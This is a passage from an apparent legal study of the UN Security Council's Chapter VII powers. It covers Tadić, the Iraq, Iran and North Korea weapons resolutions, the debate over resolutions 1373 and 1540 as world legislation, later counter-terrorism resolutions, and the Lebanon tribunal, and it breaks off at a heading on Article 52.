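In *Tadić* (1995), the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, but not an unlimited one. The Council is an organ of a treaty-based organisation, and the Charter does not place it above the law. The judges thought a court could test a finding of aggression more easily than a finding of a threat to the peace, which they called "more of a political concept". Even a finding of a threat must stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter.

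The judges in Tadić's case did not have to decide the limits of what counts as a threat to the peace. Fighting had been going on in the former Yugoslavia since long before the Council created the tribunal. If the war was international, it was plainly a breach of the peace. If it was a civil war, it was a threat to the peace under the Council's settled practice, for which the judges cited the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. Tadić had also stopped disputing the Council's finding by the time of his appeal. The judges' remarks on the limits therefore give little help to a government that wants to know whether some new danger qualifies.

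The judges' reliance on practice matters more for the question of consent. They said that UN members in general had come to understand Article 39 to cover civil wars. On that view, the meaning of "threat to the peace" had grown through what the Council did and what members accepted, without an amendment for states to ratify.

Tadić's defence also argued that Article 41 did not cover courts, because the measures it names, such as cutting trade, are all things for governments to do. The judges replied that these are "merely illustrative examples". The article requires only that a measure not involve armed force, and the Council may act through its own bodies as well as through member states. The judges held that creating the tribunal fell "squarely within" Article 41. They also rejected the argument that the continuing war made the tribunal unlawful, because they refused to test a measure's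 legality by whether it had succeeded.

Other judges gave the Council even more discretion. In the case of Joseph Kanyabashi, a trial chamber of the similar tribunal for Rwanda held that the Council's assessments of when and how to act are "not justiciable", meaning that a court cannot review them. In 2006 the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals chamber said the Council had acted "as a legislator" when it adopted the tribunal's statute, according to *Functions and powers*, a page in the case-law database of the IRMCT, which took over the two tribunals' remaining work.

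The Council has used this open list widely. It has frozen assets, banned trade in diamonds, timber and coal that paid for wars, and cut off luxury goods to put pressure on leaders. It has also settled a border and run a compensation fund. As of January 2022 it had fourteen sanctions regimes in force. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* argues that Article 41 contains no time limit either, so a measure can be permanent if peace requires it. Some writers disagree and compare the Council to a police force, which deals with emergencies and then withdraws. The Charter's text favours the chapter's view, since only Article 40 describes measures as provisional. But Article 39 ties every measure to maintaining or restoring peace, so the Council's finding affects what it can sensibly order, and a vague finding makes a detailed order harder to defend.

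### Iraq's weapons

Some of the Council's most detailed orders have restricted what a state may build. The orders against Iraq, Iran and North Korea each applied to one country and were based on a specific finding about its conduct, although in Iran's case the clearest finding came from another body.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council found a breach of international peace and security the same day. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi forces out in February 1991, and on 3 April the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and two abstentions.

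The UN Security Council's resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to accept the destruction of all its chemical and biological weapons and all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to give up the laboratories and plants used to research and produce them, and agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons.

The legal basis was Chapter VII, together with the Council's 1990 finding. In the preamble to resolution 687, the Council also cited reports that Iraq had sought materials for a nuclear weapons programme, contrary to its duties under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had ratified. Iraq had signed but not ratified the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. The Council invited it to ratify, but required it to destroy its biological weapons whether or not it did. Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms within days and ratified the convention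 that June.

The Council created a Special Commission to inspect Iraqi sites and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks how states use nuclear material. Inspectors soon uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme that the agency's routine checks had missed. By the commission's count, its teams oversaw the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents. The Council made lifting its embargo on Iraqi oil conditional on compliance. It never found that Iraq had complied, and it lifted the embargo only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion.

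Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, who left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists 39 Council resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait from the end of 1991 to 2002, on top of 24 in the two years before. New inspections began in November 2002 and lasted less than four months, until the American-led invasion. An American-led survey team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The Council lifted the weapons restrictions in December 2010.

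Iraq had thus largely disarmed, but it had not convinced the governments that mattered. The conditions were also unusual, because Iraq had just lost a war, inspectors had a formal right to go almost anywhere, and the oil embargo gave the Council great leverage. The embargo was one of the sweeping sanctions of the early 1990s, which harmed whole populations so severely that the Council later came to prefer measures against named people and companies. Iraq also paid compensation for the war from its oil revenue, through a fund that has awarded about $52.4 billion to victims of the invasion.

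### Iran's enrichment

In September 2005 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, which required it to declare its nuclear material. The board then asked Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and reported the matter to the Council. Enrichment makes fuel for power stations, but further enrichment makes material for bombs.

On 31 July 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. Acting under Article 40 "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA", it demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research and development. Iran replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under Article 103, that right could not override a binding Council decision. The Council had therefore added to Iran's duties, because Iran could now breach them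 by doing something that the treaty it had ratified did not forbid.

Iran carried on, and in December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737 under Article 41. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and its heavy-water projects, and ordered all states to stop supplying Iran with listed nuclear and missile goods.

Neither resolution contains an explicit Article 39 determination. In resolution 1696 the Council said that it was "concerned by the proliferation risks" of the programme and mindful of its responsibility for peace. A finding is arguably implied, since Article 41 has no purpose without one. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* mentions that possibility but maintains that the Council should make the determination before it uses any part of Chapter VII. That is the sounder course for a drafter. The omission did little damage here because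 the IAEA board had already made a specific finding, no Council member voted against resolution 1737, and the text cited Article 41 by number. Citing only that article also made it hard to read the resolution as permission to use force.

The IAEA monitored compliance and reported to the Council, and a committee of Council members oversaw the sanctions. In mid-2006 Iran was running a test line of 164 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In August 2010 inspectors counted 8,856 at the Natanz plant, of which 3,772 were enriching. Iran had also begun that year to enrich some uranium to nearly 20 per cent, far above the level most power stations use. The Council tightened its measures several times, ending with resolution 1929 in June 2010, which Brazil and Turkey opposed. The sanctions made the programme more expensive and parts harder to buy, but by then they had not stopped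 it. Resolution 2231 replaced these duties in 2015 under a negotiated deal, and the earlier sanctions returned in 2025.

### North Korea's bombs and missiles

North Korea had tried to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announcing its withdrawal in January 2003. In early October 2006 it said that it would test a nuclear weapon. The Council's president warned that a test would be "a clear threat to international peace and security", and North Korea carried one out on 9 October. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, determining that the threat now existed. The resolution cited both Chapter VII and Article 41, so its legal basis was much clearer than in Iran's case.

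The Council demanded that North Korea conduct no more nuclear tests or ballistic missile launches. It also decided that the country must suspend its missile programme and abandon its nuclear weapons in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner". All states had to stop supplying North Korea with heavy weapons, listed nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods.

The Council then demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the treaty, and repeated the demand in resolution 1874 of June 2009, after a second test. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* treats this as a case of the Council bypassing a state's consent to be bound by treaties or released from them. North Korea never retracted its withdrawal. The demand mattered less in practice than it seems to, because the resolution itself imposed the duty to disarm, whether or not North Korea was still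 a party to the treaty.

Later resolutions restricted trade and education. In March 2016 the Council ordered states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in fields that could help the country's weapons programmes, such as advanced physics and advanced computer simulation. In December 2017 it capped North Korea's imports of refined oil products at 500,000 barrels a year. These measures did not reverse the nuclear programme. North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

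Monitoring was the weak point of the sanctions. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009, so nobody could check its sites in person. That year the Council set up a panel of experts, which worked from outside the country and used shipping records, satellite images and reports from governments to investigate how North Korea evaded the sanctions. The panel's mandate needed regular renewal, which Russia vetoed in March 2024, and the panel closed a month later. The duties in resolution 1718 have no end date, so they still bind North Korea and every other member.

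## Rules for every state: resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Council's weapons orders each named one country. Other states had duties under them, such as refusing to sell listed goods to Iran, but only in their dealings with the named country. But in September 2001 the Council told every government what to put in its criminal law, whether or not terrorists had ever operated on its territory.

Lawyers call this a legislative resolution, meaning one that imposes general duties on all states, is not tied to one conflict, and has no end date. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, dates the practice to 2001. In the 1990s the Council administered territories, created war crimes tribunals, settled a border and decided compensation questions, but in his account each step served to restore peace after a particular conflict.

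### What resolution 1373 requires

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The United States had proposed it, and the Council held no public debate on the text.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* (2001) rests on Chapter VII and on a finding that any act of international terrorism threatens international peace and security. Paragraph 1 is about money. All states must:

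- prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts;
- make it a crime to provide or collect funds wilfully for such acts;
- freeze "without delay" the assets of people who commit or attempt them, and of entities those people control;
- forbid anyone in their territory to make funds or financial services available to such people.

Paragraph 2 extends beyond finance, requiring states to deny terrorists support and safe haven and to warn other states of planned attacks. States must make terrorist acts serious crimes in their own law, with punishments that reflect their seriousness, and bring those responsible to justice. They must also help one another with criminal investigations and control their borders and the issuing of identity papers.

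The Council opened paragraphs 1 and 2 of resolution 1373 with "Decides" but paragraph 3 with "Calls upon". In paragraph 3 it asked states to exchange information, to check that asylum seekers had not taken part in terrorism, and to join the existing treaties on terrorism "as soon as possible". "Calls upon" can create a duty under the Namibia test, but it probably does not here, because the drafters had used the stronger verb in the first two paragraphs.

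The rest of resolution 1373 deals mostly with monitoring. The Council set up a committee of all its members, later known as the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and called on every state to report within 90 days on what it had done. The Council borrowed the idea of a committee from its sanctions regimes.

### The treaty behind it

Much of paragraph 1 came from a treaty, the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and had four when the Council voted: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, pointed out that the United States had signed early and campaigned for the convention but had not yet sent it to the Senate. The United States ratified it on 26 June 2002, almost nine months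 after helping to impose similar duties on all other states.

The Council took the core of the convention and left much of the rest.

| Subject | 1999 convention | Resolution 1373 |
|---|---|---|
| The crime of financing | Wilfully providing or collecting funds, intending or knowing that they will pay for terrorism | Almost the same words |
| What counts as terrorism | Crimes under nine listed treaties, and violence against civilians meant to intimidate a population or compel a government | No definition |
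| Purely domestic cases | Mostly excluded | No exclusion |
| Freezing | Funds used or set aside for the crime | All assets of the people concerned |
| Helping other states | "The greatest measure of assistance"; bank secrecy is no excuse | The same phrase, without the rule on bank secrecy |
| People accused | Fair treatment; a state may refuse to extradite someone who would face persecution | Nothing equivalent in the binding paragraphs |
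| Disputes between states | Arbitration, then the International Court of Justice, unless a state opts out | No procedure |
| Leaving | One year's notice | Not possible |

The missing definition of terrorism has probably mattered most. Governments had argued for decades over who counts as a terrorist, though the convention's drafters had agreed on wording for one crime. Resolution 1373 required each government to make terrorism a serious offence but let it define the term. In resolution 1566 of October 2004, the Council described the kind of violence it had in mind but did not oblige states to write that description into their laws.

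The resolution is thus both narrower and wider than the treaty. Even a government that had ratified the treaty took on new obligations in 2001, since it had never agreed to freeze all of a suspect's property. But the Council did not order any state to ratify. Szasz saw this as reluctance to make treaty membership compulsory, and compared it with the Council's treatment of Iraq in 1991, when it only "invited" the defeated country to ratify the biological weapons convention.

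### What resolution 1540 requires

The second legislative resolution, 1540, began with a September 2003 speech in which President George W. Bush asked the Council for a binding text against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The existing treaties mainly covered the conduct of states, and evidence of private smuggling was growing. In early 2004 Pakistan exposed a network, run by the nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, that had sold nuclear technology abroad. According to Christer Ahlström, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the sponsors wanted to fill the gap quickly and avoid the long, politically difficult talks that amending the treaties would have required.

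The Council adopted the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) on 28 April 2004. Some writers have since proposed it as a model for rules on AI. Its main duties are in the first three paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1: states must not support any non-state actor that tries to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority.
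- Paragraph 2: states must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using these weapons, and from helping or financing anyone who does.
- Paragraph 3: states must account for and secure sensitive materials, guard the places that hold them, police their borders, and control exports, transit and the related finance.

In paragraph 4 the Council created a committee for no longer than two years and called for first reports within six months. Under paragraph 5, states may not interpret the resolution in a way that alters anyone's rights or duties under the existing treaties. Later paragraphs contain requests, including a call to draw up national lists of controlled goods, and offers of help.

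Resolution 1373 had drawn on a single treaty, the financing convention, whereas resolution 1540 drew on parts of three. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed parties to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons require their parties to outlaw those weapons in domestic law. The Council extended the duty to pass domestic bans to nuclear weapons, and to states that had joined none of the three treaties. It left out inspection, the schedules of controlled chemicals that make the chemical weapons convention workable, and any duty on states to give up their own weapons.

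The General Assembly later adopted a treaty on part of the subject, the convention against nuclear terrorism, in April 2005. Negotiations had taken some seven years, and the convention entered into force in 2007. This supports the sponsors' claim that a treaty would have been slow, but it also shows that a treaty was possible, at least for nuclear weapons.

### The debate of 22 April 2004

Six governments without a veto, among them Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for a public meeting before the vote on resolution 1540. The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* lists 51 delegations as speakers, more than a quarter of the membership. Almost all of them agreed that terrorists must not get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but they disagreed about whether the Council's fifteen members could make law on the subject for every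 state.

A few members openly acknowledged that the Council was legislating and supported the draft of resolution 1540. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the Spanish ambassador, whose government co-sponsored the draft, said that the Council "is legislating for the entire international community" and should therefore consult widely and aim for consensus. The Angolan ambassador described resolution 1373 as legislation too, and welcomed the new draft. The Philippine ambassador conceded that the draft "deviates from time-tested modes of creating multilateral obligations". He accepted it as an exceptional measure, but thought that "those who are bound should be heard".

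A larger group accepted the draft only as an exception. Algeria's ambassador said that the Charter clearly gives the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the Council had to act because the threat was grave and no binding rules were in place. Switzerland wanted a provisional regime with a review, and would allow the Council a legislative role only "in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need". South Korea took nearly the same position. Singapore's ambassador agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said there was too little time for one. New Zealand called the draft a stopgap and supported it partly because it would restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside the disarmament treaties.

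Others denied the power outright or came close. Indonesia held that "legal obligations can only be created and assumed on a voluntary basis". Cuba insisted on signature and ratification, and Iran said that the Charter does not make the Council "a global legislature". Pakistan, then an elected member, objected to duties that "sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted", and noted that the five states with a veto were keeping their own nuclear weapons. In the afternoon record, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Nepal warned that the Council should not become "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one".

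India's objection was the most closely tied to parliaments. Its ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, said in the debate that the Council was taking on ever wider legislative powers, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" The day before the vote, Nambiar (2004) stated in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that India could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. Nor would it accept outside standards, "whatever their source", on matters within its Parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty.

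India's first point did not apply to the draft, which required no state to join or obey a treaty. Its second point went much further than Article 25 allows. A member that has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions cannot exempt whatever its legislature controls, since that would exempt most of what governments do. Nambiar's letter is better read as a political warning than as a legal reservation, which the Charter does not provide for.

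The main sponsors avoided the word "legislation". The British representative, Adam Thomson, described the draft as "a cooperative approach" that would leave each state to decide what steps it needed. Wang reads the British statement as a denial that the resolution was legislation, though Thomson did not quite say that. France's ambassador said the Council was setting goals and each state would choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. These were fair descriptions of the text, but they do not answer the objection, because the Council was still instructing states to pass laws even if legislatures chose the wording.

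After the vote in the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), the British ambassador, Sir Emyr Jones Parry, said that resolution 1540 "requires all States to adopt robust national legislation" and that its duties applied to permanent members as much as to anyone else.

#### Chapter VII and the changes to the draft

Much of the meeting was about Chapter VII. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year before, citing older Council resolutions as legal justification, and several delegations feared that a new Chapter VII text would be used the same way. Brazil, Algeria and Jordan argued that Chapter VII was unnecessary because Article 25 would make the decisions binding anyway. Their reading of Article 25 was correct under the Namibia opinion. Spain wanted Chapter VII to put the binding effect beyond doubt, and Thomson said that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

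South Africa's ambassador pointed out that the draft had no list of controlled items, although hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics all handle materials that someone could misuse. Without a list, he said, each state would decide for itself which items to control.

The sponsors kept Chapter VII and added no list, but they revised the text three times. They added a reference to disarmament to the preamble, used the word "henceforth" to show that the rules were not retroactive, and limited one call for support of treaties to states that had joined them. They also extended the committee's life from six months to two years. They grouped the paragraphs that begin with "Decides" at Pakistan's request, so that readers could see which ones bind. They had already deleted a reference to interdiction at China's request.

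All fifteen members then voted in favour. Immediately after voting, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that "the Security Council cannot legislate for the world". He hoped that states would soon negotiate treaties to relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities".

### What states did afterwards

By 2003 all 191 members of the United Nations had filed at least one report on resolution 1373 with the Counter-Terrorism Committee, although many were late. Nearly 190 states have now joined the financing convention. The resolution was not the only reason, because the September 11 attacks had changed governments' minds, and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, was also pressing countries to ratify. But most states ratified the convention only after the Council had imposed its own duty on them.

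Reporting under resolution 1540 was slower. In April 2006, eighteen months after the deadline, 129 states had reported to the committee and 62 had not. By the committee's 2016 review, 176 had reported, and by 2022 about 185 of 193 had. The committee also found that 65 states had legislation against the spread of these weapons in 2006, and 140 had it in 2011.

To compare states, the committee fills in a table for each one, with a space for every relevant law or control. Wang cites the 2016 review's total of 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each member, which gives some idea of how much work three paragraphs can create for a small ministry. An entry shows that a rule exists but gives little indication of whether anyone enforces it.

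Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that Resolution 1540's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the committee and supporting states could secure implementation everywhere. They have not yet done so. The UK government's recent statement to the Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, called full implementation "a long-term task" and thanked Panama, which chaired the committee in 2025, for the first voluntary reference guide on export controls. The guide is a modest tool that partly addresses the complaint South Africa made about lists 21 years earlier.

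The Council has repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate, most recently in November 2022, when it extended the mandate to 2032.

In June 2005 India's Parliament passed a law that made it a crime to transfer weapons of mass destruction, or the technology for them, to non-state actors. The government could present this as a free choice by a responsible nuclear power, but the law did much of what paragraphs 2 and 3 of resolution 1540 required.

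### Did the Council have the power?

The best argument for the Council's competence is the text of the Charter. Article 39 covers "any" threat to the peace, without requiring the threat to be limited to a particular place or time. Article 41 lists measures the Council may take, and the appeal judges in Tadić called that list illustrative. If the Council may create a criminal court under Article 41, it is hard to see why it may not require states to criminalize conduct. Article 2(7) keeps the United Nations out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

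This argument has a weakness. The examples in Article 41 are all ways of putting pressure on a particular party, and the tribunal dealt with a single war. A permanent duty on every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism doesn't target anyone in particular, so it may not count as an "enforcement measure". But the wording of the article doesn't rule out such a duty, and courts have read the Council's powers generously. In a 1962 advisory opinion on the cost of peacekeeping, the International Court of Justice presumed that the United Nations acts lawfully when its action is appropriate to one of its stated purposes.

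Supporters also argue that such resolutions are necessary. Asada (2007), in *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes the older treaties on terrorism as a patchwork, with no guarantee that a new treaty will be ready in time for a new kind of attack. The financing convention's four ratifications illustrate his point. But urgency justifies a quick rule better than a permanent one. If speed was the reason, the Council could have set an expiry date and let a treaty take over, as Egypt, Nigeria and Switzerland suggested in different ways.

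Szasz welcomed the Council's new role, provided it used the power prudently. He saw ordinary treaty-making as weak, citing the nuclear test-ban treaty, which cannot enter into force without firm opponents such as India. Talmon's *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) also accepted the power, within limits.

Critics start from the role the drafters gave the Council. Wang cites the British scholar Matthew Happold, who argued in 2003 that the Council may respond only to particular situations and so exceeded its powers when it imposed general duties with no end date. Björn Elberling titled his 2005 article *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council*. Egypt's ambassador raised a practical objection in the 2004 debate, saying that the Council's "temporary and immediate" way of working made it poorly suited to writing rules that need long preparation and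 lasting supervision.

The critics' claim that the Council may act only on particular situations has some support in the Charter. Article 40 refers to "the parties concerned" and to preventing "an aggravation of the situation", which suggests a specific conflict. But Article 40 deals only with provisional measures, and the drafters did not repeat this wording in Articles 39 and 41. The critics are therefore inferring a limit that the drafters could easily have written down. The inference is reasonable, since most people in 1945 thought of the Council as a police force, but it is a weak basis for telling a government that it may ignore a unanimous resolution.

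The San Francisco record supports the critics more, because governments there refused to give the United Nations a general power to make law. But the proposal they rejected was about the General Assembly, and they gave the Council a wide and undefined power over threats to the peace. The record is good evidence against a power to legislate on any subject, and much weaker evidence against a general rule aimed at a real threat.

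Pakistan argued more narrowly that the spread of weapons of mass destruction by non-state actors might be a real threat but was not an imminent one, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. This did not persuade other members. Chemical weapons had killed people in the Tokyo underground in 1995, and the Council had been calling the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat since 1992.

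Under the ordinary rules, a state can decline to sign a treaty or object persistently to a new custom, and all states are legally equal when they make law. Marschik points out that general legislation under Chapter VII removes both the ability to opt out and this equality. This is a serious objection, but it concerns legitimacy more than legality, since every binding resolution treats permanent members, elected members and other states unequally, and the Charter provides for that.

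#### Does compliance count as consent?

Both sides cite the conduct of states as support. UN members did not reject either resolution, and they filed reports and passed laws. In December 2001, when the General Assembly urged states to join the financing convention, it referred to the Council's call to do so. One could say, as the judges in the Tadić case did about civil wars, that members have come to accept a wider reading of Chapter VII.

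The 2004 record makes it difficult to show that states share an interpretation of the Charter that lets the Council legislate. They would have to comply because they accept that power, and several said they did not. Algeria and Pakistan voted for resolution 1540 but denied that the Council can legislate. India passed a law but rejected the principle. Their behaviour is better evidence that they thought the resolution was binding or useful than that they gave the Council a standing right to make more like it.

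An earlier episode shows that objections can have some effect. In July 2002 the Council adopted resolution 1422, which asked the International Criminal Court to refrain for a year from investigating peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court's treaty. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter, and many states criticised the text in the Council. The Council renewed the request once, in 2003, and in 2004 the United States gave up seeking another renewal.

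Wang takes a position between the two camps. He says the Council has no power to legislate, but he treats the resolutions as still binding, though a misuse of lawful power. He also suggests that necessity, the need to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, may excuse the Council's actions. He does not consider resolutions a separate source of international law, and in discussing the Council's Namibia decision he traces states' duties to the Charter and not directly to the resolution.

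Wang's conclusion fits what governments did better than the theories on either side. Its weakness is that it relies on the idea of misused power, or *détournement de pouvoir*, which comes from French administrative law, where courts annul decisions on that ground. The 1951 treaty on the European Coal and Steel Community, which Wang cites, also listed it among the grounds for annulment. A Council resolution that misuses power stands mainly because no court has a general right to review and annul it, so Wang's conclusion depends as much on the limits of courts' powers as on the nature of the fault.

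The two resolutions also have different weaknesses. The Council adopted the financing rules in resolution 1373 without debate, although every government had already had a chance to shape most of their content in the General Assembly. The Council held an unusually open debate on resolution 1540, but no treaty conference had settled the duties it imposed. Marschik observes that states reacted much more strongly to resolution 1540, by which time they knew that resolution 1373 had not been a one-off.

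### Foreign fighters and airline passengers

By 2014 thousands of people had travelled to Syria and Iraq to join the Islamic State. On 24 September, in a meeting that President Barack Obama chaired, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2178 under Chapter VII. It required all states to prevent the recruitment and transport of people who go abroad for terrorism. States also had to make it a serious crime for their nationals to travel, or try to travel, for that purpose, and for anyone to pay for or organise such journeys. Finally, they had to stop suspects about whom they had credible information from entering or crossing their territory.

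Resolution 2178 was general in the same way as 1373, in that it applied to travel to any country and had no end date. It also obliged states to punish conduct at an earlier stage, since a person could commit the new crime by buying a ticket with the intention of travelling for terrorism. The Council again left "terrorist" undefined, though it required states to act consistently with human rights law. In *Human Rights Rollbacks under UN Security Council Resolution 2178*, which Wang also cites, Letta Tayler of Human Rights Watch counted at least 47 countries that had passed laws on foreign fighters since 2013. The Council's instruction led to both the rapid legislation and the criticism of its content.

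In December 2017 the Council went further with resolution 2396, again unanimously. All states had to:

- require airlines to send passengers' details to the authorities in advance;
- build the capacity to collect and analyse airline booking records;
- keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists;
- develop systems for collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints.

In 2014 the Council had only called on states to require advance passenger information, but three years later it decided that they must. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, and bodies working with it had already issued technical guidelines on passenger details and booking records. A state that had regarded these guidelines as good practice now had a duty under the UN Charter to build systems for handling this data, without a new treaty or a vote in its parliament.

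Wang argues that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions over the past decade, after learning from the reaction to resolution 1540. Resolution 2396 is hard to reconcile with this claim. However, the Council has limited its general rules to terrorists and private individuals who might arm them, whom hardly any government would defend in public.

### The 2024 drafts on weapons in space

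In February 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which Russia and the United States have both ratified, bans its parties from putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not from developing them for that purpose.

The United States and Japan drafted a resolution that affirmed the treaty duty and asked all states not to develop weapons of mass destruction designed for orbit. More than 60 states co-sponsored it. The draft did not invoke Chapter VII or require states to pass laws, so its new request would have been much weaker than the obligations in resolution 1540. On 24 April 2024, thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft.

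Russia and China had first proposed an amendment that would have extended the text to weapons of every kind in space. It won seven votes, two short of the nine it needed. Russia then proposed its own draft with the wider ban. On 20 May, seven members voted for it, seven voted against and Switzerland abstained. The United States and its allies said that nobody could verify such a ban and Russia was trying to draw attention away from its veto.

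Resolutions 1373 and 1540 had placed little burden on the permanent members, because the rules targeted private groups and did not restrict the five states' own arsenals. The American and Japanese draft, however, concerned a weapon that one of the five was suspected of building.

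## Putting an unratified agreement into force: the Lebanon tribunal and similar cases

With resolutions 1373 and 1540, the Council took duties from treaties and imposed them on every state. It has also acted where an agreement lacked one state's ratification. The clearest case is Lebanon, whose government signed an agreement on a criminal court in early 2007 but could not get it through parliament. The Council set a date on which the agreement's provisions would take effect anyway.

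### Why the United Nations avoided a treaty in 1993

The reasoning behind this goes back to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In resolution 808 of February 1993, the Council decided to create a tribunal but not how, and asked Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali for proposals within 60 days if possible.

In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General*, Boutros-Ghali first described the normal method, in which the General Assembly or a special conference would draw up a treaty and states would then sign and ratify it. This would allow detailed discussion of every issue and let each government decide whether to join.

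He objected that a treaty would take a long time to write and longer to collect enough ratifications, and that even then there could be "no guarantee" that the states whose membership mattered most would ratify. The second objection was more serious, because governments whose soldiers and officials might stand trial had the least reason to join. He also advised against having the Assembly draft or review the tribunal's statute, because the Council had called the matter urgent.

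A decision under Chapter VII would take effect at once and oblige all states to cooperate. Boutros-Ghali thought it legally sound because the Council had already found a threat to the peace in the former Yugoslavia, and because it had created other bodies under Chapter VII after the war over Kuwait. Under the limits he described, how long the tribunal lasted would depend on the restoration of peace in the region, and its judges would be independent of the Council. The Council would not be claiming to "legislate", because the tribunal would apply existing humanitarian law.

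The Council can create a court by resolution, but it would be unfair for that court to convict someone of an act that was not a crime when it was committed. He therefore proposed that the tribunal apply only rules that were "beyond any doubt part of customary law", so that it would not matter which states had ratified which conventions.

The Council adopted the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute unanimously on 25 May 1993, in resolution 827. Two years later, the appeal judges in Tadić's case upheld its choice to create the tribunal by resolution. By contrast, the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the permanent International Criminal Court, took four years to enter into force after states adopted it in July 1998. But the Yugoslavia tribunal's first trial, Tadić's, did not open until May 1996.

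### The agreement that Lebanon's parliament never voted on

On 14 February 2005, a bomb in Beirut killed Rafiq Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and 22 other people. Many Lebanese suspected Syria, which denied involvement. That December, Prime Minister Fouad Siniora asked the United Nations for a tribunal "of an international character", and in March 2006 the Council asked the Secretary-General to negotiate an agreement with the Lebanese government to establish one. The negotiations finished in September.

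By then the tribunal had become part of a struggle over who governed Lebanon. Siniora's coalition opposed Syrian influence. President Émile Lahoud, the Speaker of parliament, Nabih Berri, and Hezbollah, the Shia party and armed movement, belonged to the rival camp. In November 2006 all the Shia ministers resigned. The cabinet approved the draft without them on 13 November and again on 25 November, four days after gunmen killed the industry minister, Pierre Gemayel.

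An official of the Ministry of Justice signed the agreement for Lebanon on 23 January 2007, and the UN's Legal Counsel, Nicolas Michel, signed it on 6 February. That day the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2007) left approval and ratification to the Lebanese authorities under their own constitution. Under Article 19, the agreement would enter into force the day after the government notified the United Nations that it had met the domestic legal requirements.

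The spring session began in March, but Berri never convened a sitting, so parliament did not vote on the agreement. According to Conciliation Resources' *Domestic legal status*, 72 of the 128 deputies belonged to the alliance that supported the tribunal, so the agreement would probably have passed. On 10 April Siniora wrote to the new Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, about parliament's "paralysis" and asked that the Council look for another way to set up the tribunal, according to Ban's report on ReliefWeb, a UN humanitarian information site.

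Michel went to Beirut to see whether the two sides could settle it themselves. On 2 May he told the Council that a political solution was unlikely and that further delay was unfair because several suspects were already in detention. He also said that all the parliamentary leaders supported having a tribunal, though Security Council Report's *June 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) notes that some of them clearly opposed the Council imposing it.

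On 14 May Siniora asked the Council for "a binding decision". He wrote that the domestic route had reached a dead end and that the opposition had refused to discuss any reservations about the text with Michel. Ban (2007) forwarded the request in *Letter dated 15 May 2007 from the Secretary-General*. He agreed that the domestic options "now appear to be exhausted", though he would have preferred the Lebanese parties to settle the matter among themselves.

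#### Two readings of Article 52

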